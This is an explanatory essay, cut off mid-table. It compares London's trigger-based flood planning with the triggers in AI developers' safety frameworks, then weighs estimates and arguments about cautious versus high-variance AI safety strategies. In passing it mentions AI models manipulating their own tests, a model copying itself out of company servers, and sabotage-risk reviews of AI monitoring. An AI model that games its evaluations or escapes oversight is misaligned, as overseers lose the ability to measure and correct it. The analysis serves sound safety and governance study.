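The American banking law of 1991 sets out in advance how far a bank's capital can fall before regulators must step in. Flood planners apply the same idea to a slower problem. They can calculate how high a tide a wall will stop, but they don't know when the wall will be too low, because nobody can predict how fast the sea will rise over a century.

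Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a method for this situation in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners first define success, for example as no floods and no more than one water shortage every ten years. They then test each measure in many possible futures to find its *tipping point*, the conditions in which it stops meeting that standard. The date when it reaches that point, its *sell-by date*, depends on how the future turns out, and a rough estimate is enough, such as 40 to 60 years from now.

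Next, planners link the measures into *pathways*, in which one measure replaces another that has reached its tipping point. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with several routes to the same destination and stations where they can change lines. They choose *signposts*, the facts they will monitor, and *triggers*, the observations that they agree in advance will make them change strategy. They carry out the first measures immediately and hold the rest back until a trigger occurs. This method is mainly for working out what to do next and when to decide, whereas Robust Decision Making can be used to find the futures in which a plan would fail.

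The map also shows which early measures would rule out later ones. One example is the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water. In a simplified analysis, Haasnoot and colleagues estimate that existing arrangements will work for about 30 years and modest improvements would add about ten more. After that, the Dutch could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dykes around it, or hold it at its present level with very large pumps. Either would prevent floods, but using the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more water for droughts.

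### Deciding before the old measure fails

When a replacement takes years to build, the trigger has to come well before the tipping point. For a sea that rises at a steady rate,

trigger level = highest level the old defence can handle − (rate of rise × time needed to replace it)

The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, rose by an average of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review by the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. At that rate, planners who need 30 years to replace a defence must decide to do so while the water is still about 11 cm below the old defence's limit. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, they must decide when it is 30 cm below. Either way, they have to commit the money while the old defence still works, which makes the decision easy to postpone.

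In *Transformational adaptation when incremental adaptations to climate change are insufficient* (2012), the geographers Robert Kates, William Travis and Thomas Wilbanks call a change transformational if it is much larger than earlier ones, is new to the region, or moves people and activities elsewhere. Such changes are hard to start because the benefits are uncertain, the costs are high, and institutions tend to protect existing arrangements.

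London made a change of this kind in the 20th century. People along the Thames had long responded to floods by raising the walls. On Canvey Island, in the outer estuary, the Lobster Smack pub stands behind a sea defence described in 1902 as "practically invulnerable". Engineers raised the defence after a disastrous flood in 1953 and again in the 1980s, and it is now level with the pub's eaves.

Higher walls were no longer enough to protect London itself. In 1967 the scientist Hermann Bondi warned the government that a major flood in London would be a "knock-out blow" to the country's nerve centre, and ministers took his advice to build a movable barrier across the Thames. According to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, planning and building the barrier and its associated defences took 30 years after the 1953 flood. Central London had weaker protection during that time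 and escaped flooding partly by luck.

### London's next barrier

The Thames Barrier will also eventually be too low. In the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014), which the government had approved in 2012, planners considered one huge investment at the start but decided it would be expensive, would damage the environment, and might leave London with a "white elephant" if the sea rose slowly.

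Instead they kept four options open for the end of the century, all of which begin with the same small steps. London could improve the existing barrier and walls, store flood water in four areas of marsh, build a new barrier downstream, or build a barrier with locks that could close on ordinary high tides as well as in storms.

In the first option, the steps depend on how far the water has risen. After a rise of 20–30 cm, engineers would raise some of the smaller defences. After 60–70 cm, they would turn the barrier's gates past their usual closed position to gain height, and after 80–90 cm they would rebuild parts of the barrier. The planners thought this option could cope with a rise of up to about 2.3 m. Their original worst case, a rise of 4.2 m, would have required a barrage that shut out the tide permanently.

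The planners based the plan on a rise of 90 cm by 2100 but wanted it to be adaptable to a much larger rise. Further research then lowered the worst case to 2.7 m, so they dropped the barrage for this century. A summary of that research, REF's *Assessing the effect of climate change on the flood risk to London*, adds that they concluded London would not need a second barrier by 2030, though it might by 2070. That barrier was estimated to cost £10–20 billion, so it was well worth finding out whether London needed it before building it.

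The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the plan's main thresholds. Two are based on the level that a tide has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year, measured from a national reference level. Engineers must raise the walls downstream of the barrier before this level exceeds 5.24 m at Southend, and the barrier's successor must be ready before it exceeds 6.5 m at the barrier. Engineers must also raise the walls upstream before the barrier has to close more than 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance.

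The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people on the floodplain and public attitudes to flood risk. It checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first full update, in 2023, changed several deadlines.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
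| First raising of walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of what follows the present barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of walls upstream | 2100 | 2090 |

So far, the original planners have been roughly right about sea-level rise but too optimistic about how long people take to organise a response. According to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the upstream walls may need raising sooner because the Thames Barrier is closing more often. The Environment Agency explains in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* that it brought forward the choice of the barrier's successor to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also now allows 10–15 years, instead of five, to plan the downstream walls.

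The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, after splitting some of the original four by location, and reports that four of the seven have very similar balances of costs and benefits. A barrier with locks is too expensive to justify on current projections, but London will probably need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first. Land on the estuary is scarce, so the agency wants to secure rights to sites for every option that needs them, years before it knows which it will build.

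### Do people obey their triggers?

The Thames record is encouraging, but changing a deadline costs little. The IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the estimated cost of the whole plan at £16 billion, and the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* acknowledges a gap between costs on that scale and the government money available. The agency has already missed one measurement in its monitoring, because it cancelled a survey of public attitudes during the coronavirus pandemic. A much harder test will come by 2040, when somebody has to commit to a multibillion-pound project while the present barrier still works.

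Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that short-term results can't prove that a planning method works. Even decades of results from one plan would not be enough without another plan to compare them with. The evidence so far shows that planners can monitor a threatened city and revise their deadlines, but not that governments will pay for the large measure when it is needed.

Successful flood defences can also mean that a later failure does more damage. The population of the area the Thames plan covers grew by 14% between 2009 and 2021, and the number of homes by 17%. The barrier's builders were advised to limit development on the floodplain as well as build defences, but the agency admits that limiting development has gone less well.

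### Triggers in AI safety frameworks

The leading AI developers also have plans with triggers. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and pair each one with safeguards that should be in place when a model has it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes three of these frameworks. Anthropic had a scale of AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" risk levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels.

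Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most useful to follow because the company publishes its revisions and some of its lapses. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind capabilities (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

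The policy was also meant to give Anthropic lead time. It required a sixfold safety margin in the scale of training, so that a warning would appear before a model was dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. This was more serious than the lapse listed alongside it, a set of tests that finished three days late.

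In 2025, developers made some of the requirements more flexible. In April, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In May, shortly before first putting its third safety level into force, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the level's security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and perhaps it was, but it made the standard easier to meet.

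On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and is the fifth since February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to keep or improve its existing protections against AI help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For AI that can automate research, it plans ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its own development work and published risk reports. Anthropic recommends that all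 developers also make a strong argument that such systems won't cause a catastrophe, but says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Models of AI races partly support this argument, since in them one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can show that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes no unconditional promise for a close race against reckless rivals, where the pressure to cut corners may be greatest.

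In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defends the rewrite he led at Anthropic. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but points out that it could always revise the policy. A reader replied in the comments that learning from experience is very different from making a promise conditional on what other companies do. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

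Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead. So no company ever tested the policy by reaching its trigger and refusing to stop. Anthropic removed the obligation to pause while it was finding it harder to tell whether it had reached the next trigger. It can still pause whenever it chooses, but rivals and governments can rely less on that than on a commitment made beforehand.

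### Agreeing on the response as well as the warning

A company can set a clear trigger for changing its strategy and still leave everyone else unprepared. Mengesha argues that AI safety frameworks focus on preventing disasters within one company and neglect how governments, rivals and infrastructure operators would respond if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but be unable to improve itself further. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or agreed responses for this case, so officials and companies might first discuss it during the emergency.

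Mengesha draws partly on experiments in which people must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When participants don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who would all prefer to cooperate. Developers who disagree about how much AI risk is too much may have the same problem, especially if they can't see how the others would respond to a warning.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to reduce that uncertainty. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans. If it found that every company was waiting for a government order while the government was waiting for the companies to report a problem, it could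 fix this before anyone needed the plans. Participants might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when their plans said they would.

Nobody has tried the registry, and the companies whose plans matter most have reasons to keep them vague. Mengesha notes that precise triggers limit managers' freedom, that false alarms create pressure to relax the rules, and that missed warnings let harm build up. A forfeited bond would also be small compared with the profits from leading the industry. The registry would more realistically help by exposing plans that don't fit together.

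### Where AI differs from a rising sea

A trigger works well for the Thames because the sea rises slowly enough for engineers to respond. Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test, and the necessary safeguards take a year to build. If scores rise by two points a month, developers must start building at 76. If scores rise by five points a month, they must start at 40. If a single new model could also add 30 points at once, they must start at 10, which is almost the same as starting now.

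One of Anthropic's current thresholds shows how late a trigger can be. A model can cross the threshold for automated research if it makes AI progress at least twice as fast as the previous best sustained rate. If a safeguard then takes a year to build, AI will advance during that year at least as much as it previously did in two. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. It also suggests that earlier thresholds which trigger milder measures might be sensible, and these look essential for safeguards that take a long time to build.

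Tests of AI models are also less reliable than tide gauges. Engineers can settle a disagreement about the height of a tide by reading the same gauge, but researchers often disagree about what a model's test results mean for its behaviour outside the test. A model might even distort the results. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, a problem flood planners don't have. Developers can use several kinds of test and look for signs of tampering, but they should still allow a wider margin for error.

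A trigger for AI would also be more credible if somebody with nothing to gain from a model's release decided whether the model had reached it. The Environment Agency does not lose customers when it reports that a flood wall is too low, but an AI company that reports a dangerous capability may have to delay a product. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk report and the resulting plans are adequate. The policy requires outside review in some cases, including when a report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information needed to judge the risk.

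Finally, AI developers and governments can react to each other's plans, unlike the sea in London's case. If one developer announces that it will stop at a certain capability, a rival might stop too or hurry to take the lead. A government might race towards a threshold if it expects a treaty to freeze everyone's position there. AI triggers therefore need to specify what the other actors will do, and the actors need some way to check that the others are doing it.

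These differences make it harder to set a good trigger for AI, but a trigger is still useful. Without one, supporters of a cautious strategy can always ask for another year, and supporters of a high-variance bet can declare that caution has failed whenever it suits them. Both sides could write down now what would change their minds. They might agree, for example, that caution is failing if developers twice release models whose dangerous capabilities they can no longer measure, or if safeguards that should take six months are still missing after a year. People would still argue about whether these are the right signs, but before they knew which side the results supported.

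The larger measure also needs preparation before the trigger, especially if putting it in place would take longer than any warning is likely to last. For a worldwide halt, governments could draft the terms, develop ways to detect secret training and rehearse the decision, much as the Environment Agency secures land for barriers it may never build. This takes resources but leaves them free to decide against a halt. Preparing is far more dangerous when the larger measure is a race to build a powerful system first, because the preparation itself increases the danger and encourages rivals to prepare too.

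## Whether cautious strategies are failing in AI: estimates and arguments

People who favour high-variance bets on AI safety usually start from the claim that caution will probably fail. There are no agreed triggers yet for judging whether caution is failing, so the claim rests mostly on arguments about how AI systems behave and on personal estimates of the danger.

### Doom, dignity and luck

Yudkowsky made the bleakest case in his 2022 essay proposing "death with dignity". He expected research into the inner workings of AI systems to produce, at best, a highly speculative warning that a system was planning to deceive its operators. He thought managers would carry on anyway, because the warning might be wrong and rivals were close behind. If the more careful companies did stop, he expected a less careful one to build the dangerous system a year or so later.

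In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the same year, explains why MIRI doesn't expect developers to solve the problem a step at a time. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding good behaviour in training, so the system may end up pursuing something that merely went along with good behaviour, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar that now leads them to junk food. Developers can find many such faults in today's systems and train them away, but MIRI expects some to appear only in systems capable enough to resist correction, so developers would have to succeed at the first attempt.

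MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and aggressively. By 2024, MIRI had decided that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than its own research, and it now argues for an international halt to development.

Karnofsky replied to this pessimism in 2023 with the phrase "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align, in which case aligned systems could soon outnumber misaligned ones and do much of the safety research. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to handle the danger badly, but he argues that this wouldn't guarantee a takeover.

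One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened. The most capable systems of the time had learned mainly by predicting text, with very little training on whether they achieved results. Developers have since relied much more on training for results, as he guessed they would. He still has a point about certainty, though. MIRI gives good reasons to expect alignment to be hard, but anyone more than 90% sure of extinction must also think that nearly all the ways it could turn out easier are very unlikely.

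### Estimates that disagree

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyses 1,321 researchers' answers to a question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

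Other groups give very different figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that subject experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely in an earlier forecasting tournament. The generalists included superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Median | Spread |
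|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | Middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| 59 people prominent in work on existential risk, February 2026 | The same from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 5% to 95% |
| Superforecasters, in the tournament | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | |
| Subject experts, in the tournament | The same | 12% | |
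| 241 AI language models, November 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% | Middle 90% of answers from 3.5% to 15.8% |

The 59 people had mostly chosen their field because they thought the danger was serious, so their high estimates are unsurprising. The language models' estimates are much closer together than people's, but Kauk doubts that this agreement is independent evidence. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so their estimates probably reflected an average of what people had written.

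Individual estimates span almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 50% for Karnofsky, more than 95% for Yudkowsky and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying on one occasion that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another that the risk was more than 50%.

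In September 2026, figures like these set off an online panic after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread widely, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about a disaster that kills more than 10% of people, which humanity could survive. Some estimates are also conditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of researchers in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

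Even a precise estimate of the chance of catastrophe would not show whether caution or a high-variance bet has better odds, because the estimate covers whatever humanity ends up doing, including any such bets that governments or companies make.

### An easy world and a hard one

Much of the disagreement concerns how hard alignment is, so a simple calculation can treat that as the only unknown. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard. In the easy world, caution succeeds 90% of the time and a bet 40%, because the bet disrupts work that would have been good enough. In the hard world, caution succeeds 2% of the time and the bet 15%. If h is the probability that the world is hard, the chances of success are

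caution: 0.90 × (1 − h) + 0.02 × h

bet: 0.40 × (1 − h) + 0.15 × h

At even odds, caution wins by 46% to 27.5%, although the bet is more than seven times as likely to succeed in the hard world. The bet wins only if h is above about 79%. In general, the break-even confidence is

loss in the easy world / (loss in the easy world + gain in the hard world)

which is 50/(50 + 13). The bet throws away 50 percentage points if alignment is easy and gains only 13 if it is hard, so someone needs to be nearly four times as confident in the hard world as in the easy one.

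At the break-even point, caution has an 80% chance of failing. Few people who have given estimates are that pessimistic. If each researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe stands in for the chance that caution fails, at most about one in 20 of those surveyed in 2023 put that chance above 70%. Of 59 people who work on existential risk, nine gave 70% or more.

The break-even figure depends heavily on the invented success rates. If the bet succeeded 30% of the time in the hard world instead of 15%, 64% confidence would be enough. If it succeeded only 5% of the time, the gambler would need 94%. A bet that did little harm in the easy world, succeeding there 80% of the time, would be worth taking at 43%. Supporters of a worldwide halt often see it as such a bet, one that would deprive humanity of some years of benefits if alignment proved easy but would rarely ruin its prospects.

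Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same all-or-nothing picture. Worley argues that if most possible outcomes are close to either total success or catastrophe, it is better for researchers to ignore some approaches that would have worked than to pursue one that unexpectedly fails. This makes sense if relying on a bad approach is fatal but ignoring a good one leaves time to find another. In the hard world, where caution almost always fails, ignoring the only approach that works is also fatal. All-or-nothing stakes are a reason to choose the plan with the best chance of success, whether it is cautious or bold.

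### The value of finding out

If someone who thought the easy and hard worlds were equally likely learned for certain which one they were in, their overall chance of success would rise from 46% to 52.5%, because they could use caution in the easy world and the bet in the hard one. This information helps most at the 79% break-even point, where it adds about 10 percentage points. It adds less than 1 point for someone already 95% sure that alignment is easy.

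The test has to be very accurate, though. Suppose it is right 80% of the time in either world. Starting from even odds, a result of "hard" would raise h to 80%, barely enough to justify the bet, and using the test would raise the overall chance of success only from 46% to 46.2%. A test that was right 95% of the time would raise the overall chance to 50.9%.

Current evidence about AI systems is much closer to the weak test. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Their judgment covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined it in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By July 2026 Anthropic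 was calling the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low".

METR reviewed the newer claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

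This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but is weak evidence about whether caution is working. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in both the hard world and the easy one, so its safety record hardly changes h. The main reason for the low risk will also disappear as models improve. Planners would learn much more from evidence that alignment training still worked in a model capable of defeating its safeguards, but testing such a model would itself be dangerous.

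Waiting for better evidence can still be worthwhile for a pessimist. Someone 90% sure that alignment is hard would have a 17.5% chance of success by betting at once. If they could find out the truth first, and caution would still work in the easy world, they would do better to wait unless the delay cut the bet's chance of success in the hard world from 15% to below 9.4%. For someone 99% sure, that chance could fall only to about 14.5%, so almost any delay would lower it too much. People that confident have the strongest reason to act immediately, but they would also do the most damage if they were wrong.

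### Does a short time justify more variance?

Some people in AI governance argue that short timelines call for bolder strategies. If superintelligence may arrive in a few years, there isn't time to explore the options at leisure or wait for slow, safe plans to work. For example, suppose a funder wants a vital organisation to exist but has found founders who are good rather than ideal. The funder should probably wait for better founders if it has 20 years, but should probably fund the ones it has found if it has only five.

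Time may be short. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

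Other forecasters have been much slower to change their minds. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups expected AI to reach that success rate only on tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026. That forecast may be too low, since the strongest systems now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though perhaps less than 80% of the time.

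A common reply to the argument for bolder strategies is that people whose median date for AI is three years away plan as if it will certainly arrive by then. Suppose a bold project would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points if AI arrives within three years, but lower it by 15 if AI takes longer, because the project would use up money and trust. Someone with a three-year median considers the two cases equally likely, so the project would lower their chance of success by 2.5 points on average. It would improve their chances only if they were more than 60% sure that AI would arrive within three years.

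Greenblatt gives one reason to concentrate on early AI arrival, which is that fewer people are preparing for it. Another is that the danger of a takeover may be greater if AI arrives early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a tentative research note, disputes the common assumption that a given effort does the most good if timelines are short. It treats this question separately from how likely each timeline is. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, so people trying to make AI go well need a portfolio of work that covers both early and late arrival.

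A portfolio suits a large funder better than a single researcher or small organisation, which may have to pick a date and plan for it. It also doesn't help with a step that affects everyone, because humanity cannot both launch a superintelligence and hold back. Short timelines can rule out the high-variance bet as well as the cautious plan. For example, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is no use if superintelligence arrives in three.

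### Four ways to survive

The two-world calculation treats caution as a single strategy, but people who expect humanity to survive have different reasons. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort these reasons into four "survival stories" and argue that each calls for a different response.

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | What it suggests people should do |
|---|---|---|
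| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI | Concentrate on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Improve alignment methods and treat AI systems as partners |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Invest in monitoring and ways of shutting systems down |

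The four stories act as successive layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. It rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if each has a 10% chance, and falls to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, if each has a 90% chance. Ordinary disagreements about each layer therefore produce very large disagreements about the overall risk. The paper's definition of destruction includes a permanent loss of human autonomy, and its estimates cover thousands of years, so they are not directly comparable with most of the surveys.

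The long horizon matters most for oversight. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to a 95% chance of disaster over 3,000 years, which is why Cappelen and colleagues think oversight would have to be almost perfect. Over 50 years, the same risk adds up to about 5%. Someone choosing a strategy for the next few decades could accept imperfect oversight if it left time to find something better.

A bet usually strengthens one layer and can weaken another. Suppose each of the four layers starts with a 10% chance of preventing destruction. A crash programme that raised alignment's chance to 15% but eliminated the chance of a ban would increase the chance of destruction from 66% to 69%. If it raised alignment's chance to 30%, it would lower the chance of destruction to 57% even without a ban. Anyone proposing such a programme should therefore say which other layers it would weaken.

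The most uncomfortable conflict is between securing a ban and preventing accidents. In what Cappelen and colleagues call the Crucial Scenario, an AI system capable of destroying a small city appears in 2030, and a safety technology stops it. Because no city is lost, nobody intervenes to slow AI development. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Safety research can thus make a ban less likely.

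Cappelen and colleagues suggest "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident or near miss into support for a ban, rather than letting accidents happen. Preventing one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and it avoids the harm the accident would have done. They add that people who favour this approach may have reason to prefer holding companies liable for harm over licensing their products beforehand, since liability prevents fewer accidents. That step goes too far for anyone who is unsure a ban would follow. In the Crucial Scenario, campaigners could publicise the near miss without the city being lost. In 1974, biologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research without waiting for a disaster.

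### Safety measures that raise the height of the fall

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go further and ask whether partial safety measures are worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

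Their argument about AI has the same structure. A serious safety failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen sooner or later. The first such failure is likely to be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens. Safety measures delay that failure until AI is more powerful, which makes the expected outcome worse.

The argument still holds if there is some chance of avoiding failure. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people, and safety measures would either prevent failure or postpone it until it killed 10 million. The measures would reduce expected deaths only if they had more than a 99.9% chance of preventing failure.

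Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. Optimists hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows, perhaps with help from AI. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that danger needs to exceed safety only briefly to cause a failure. Others propose limiting the damage from a failure. A third group objects to judging everything by the first failure, since people might learn from it or gain enough from AI beforehand to outweigh it.

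As the third reply shows, the climber's early fall saves her life only if she then stops climbing. If AI developers carried on after a disaster that killed 10,000 people, they would later reach the same level of danger anyway, and withholding safety measures would have added a smaller disaster to the larger one. As in the Crucial Scenario, the argument depends on whether people would stop after an early failure. The argument also overlooks that someone could persuade the climber to come down while she is only four feet up.

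The climber analogy is still a useful warning about measures that make AI seem safe enough to deploy more widely without fixing the faults that would matter in a stronger system. METR's October 2026 finding that weak capabilities did more than safeguards to keep the risk low makes the warning more relevant. But someone who gives the easy world a substantial chance also has to count the cases in which safety measures are enough to keep humanity safe.

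### Miracles, wishes and unnoticed chances

Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone about cautious strategies, yet he rejects most desperate bets. One reason is that people tend to assume whatever their plan requires. They reason that everyone is doomed if the assumption is false, so they may as well act as if it were true, and then they do the same with the next inconvenient fact. Yudkowsky says that a person could use this argument only once, if it worked at all. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has less than a 1% chance of being relevant.

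In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the warning but points out that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right. Someone can sensibly work on one of them while thinking the others unlikely. The mistake is to start the work and then forget how unlikely the others are.

A second objection is that people overrate their own plans. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that in an untested field as difficult as AI alignment, a plan that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working really has none. In the example with two worlds, even a milder discount that cut the bet's apparent chance in the hard world from 15% to 2% would leave it with no advantage there, and no amount of pessimism about alignment could then justify it.

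But nobody has tried a cautious plan on a superintelligence either, so estimates of its success may need to be lowered too. If a cautious plan's chance of success in the easy world is 60% rather than 90%, and the other figures stay the same, the break-even confidence falls from 79% to 61%. Ladish also worries that constant criticism reduces the supply of ideas, and mentions a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated after hearing that every plan would fail.

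Commenters on Ladish's essay thought a third danger was the most serious. Unlike card players, people choosing an AI strategy don't know all the outs, so a desperate plan may destroy chances that its author never noticed. One commenter observed that if the next few turns might go better than expected, ordinary good play will nearly always beat a desperate move. Another imagined 100 people playing to their own outs and getting in each other's way.

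Suppose caution in the hard world has an extra 5% chance of success through something nobody has thought of, and the bet would ruin it. The bet's advantage there shrinks from 13 points to 8, and the confidence in the hard world needed to break even rises from 79% to 86%. Ladish replied that if Yudkowsky is right, humanity has no outs (remaining ways to succeed), so finding one matters more than protecting others. Ladish admitted knowing of none and was working on things that a future out might need.

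Yudkowsky doubts there are many pleasant surprises to protect. He says that when people misunderstand a difficult problem, it usually turns out harder than they thought, just as a rocket built on a mistaken theory is more likely to explode than to land on target. He still advises people to stay in a position to use any lucky break.

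## The bets AI companies, governments and researchers have made or proposed

Yudkowsky rejects most desperate plans, but he and Soares want one drastic step, a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Others are betting on building powerful AI carefully to influence how everyone else builds it, on having AI systems do the alignment research, or on making people more intelligent first. All these people disagree about which plan is the gamble because they disagree about what will happen if nobody tries theirs.

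### Stopping everyone

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), includes the main article of Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. Each member country would promise not to develop superintelligence. It would also forbid work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows how much more progress would be enough to reach it. Members would help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop development in countries that had not joined.

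*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's fuller version of the plan, which has two parts. The *Off Switch* is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure, such as controls on specialised chips, that would let governments stop dangerous AI work on demand. The *Halt* is a worldwide moratorium that would use this infrastructure and last until researchers had good reason to think they could resume safely, which might take decades.

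Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Under a Light-Touch approach, companies keep developing AI with little regulation. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck rival projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in, such as permanent tyranny |
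|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
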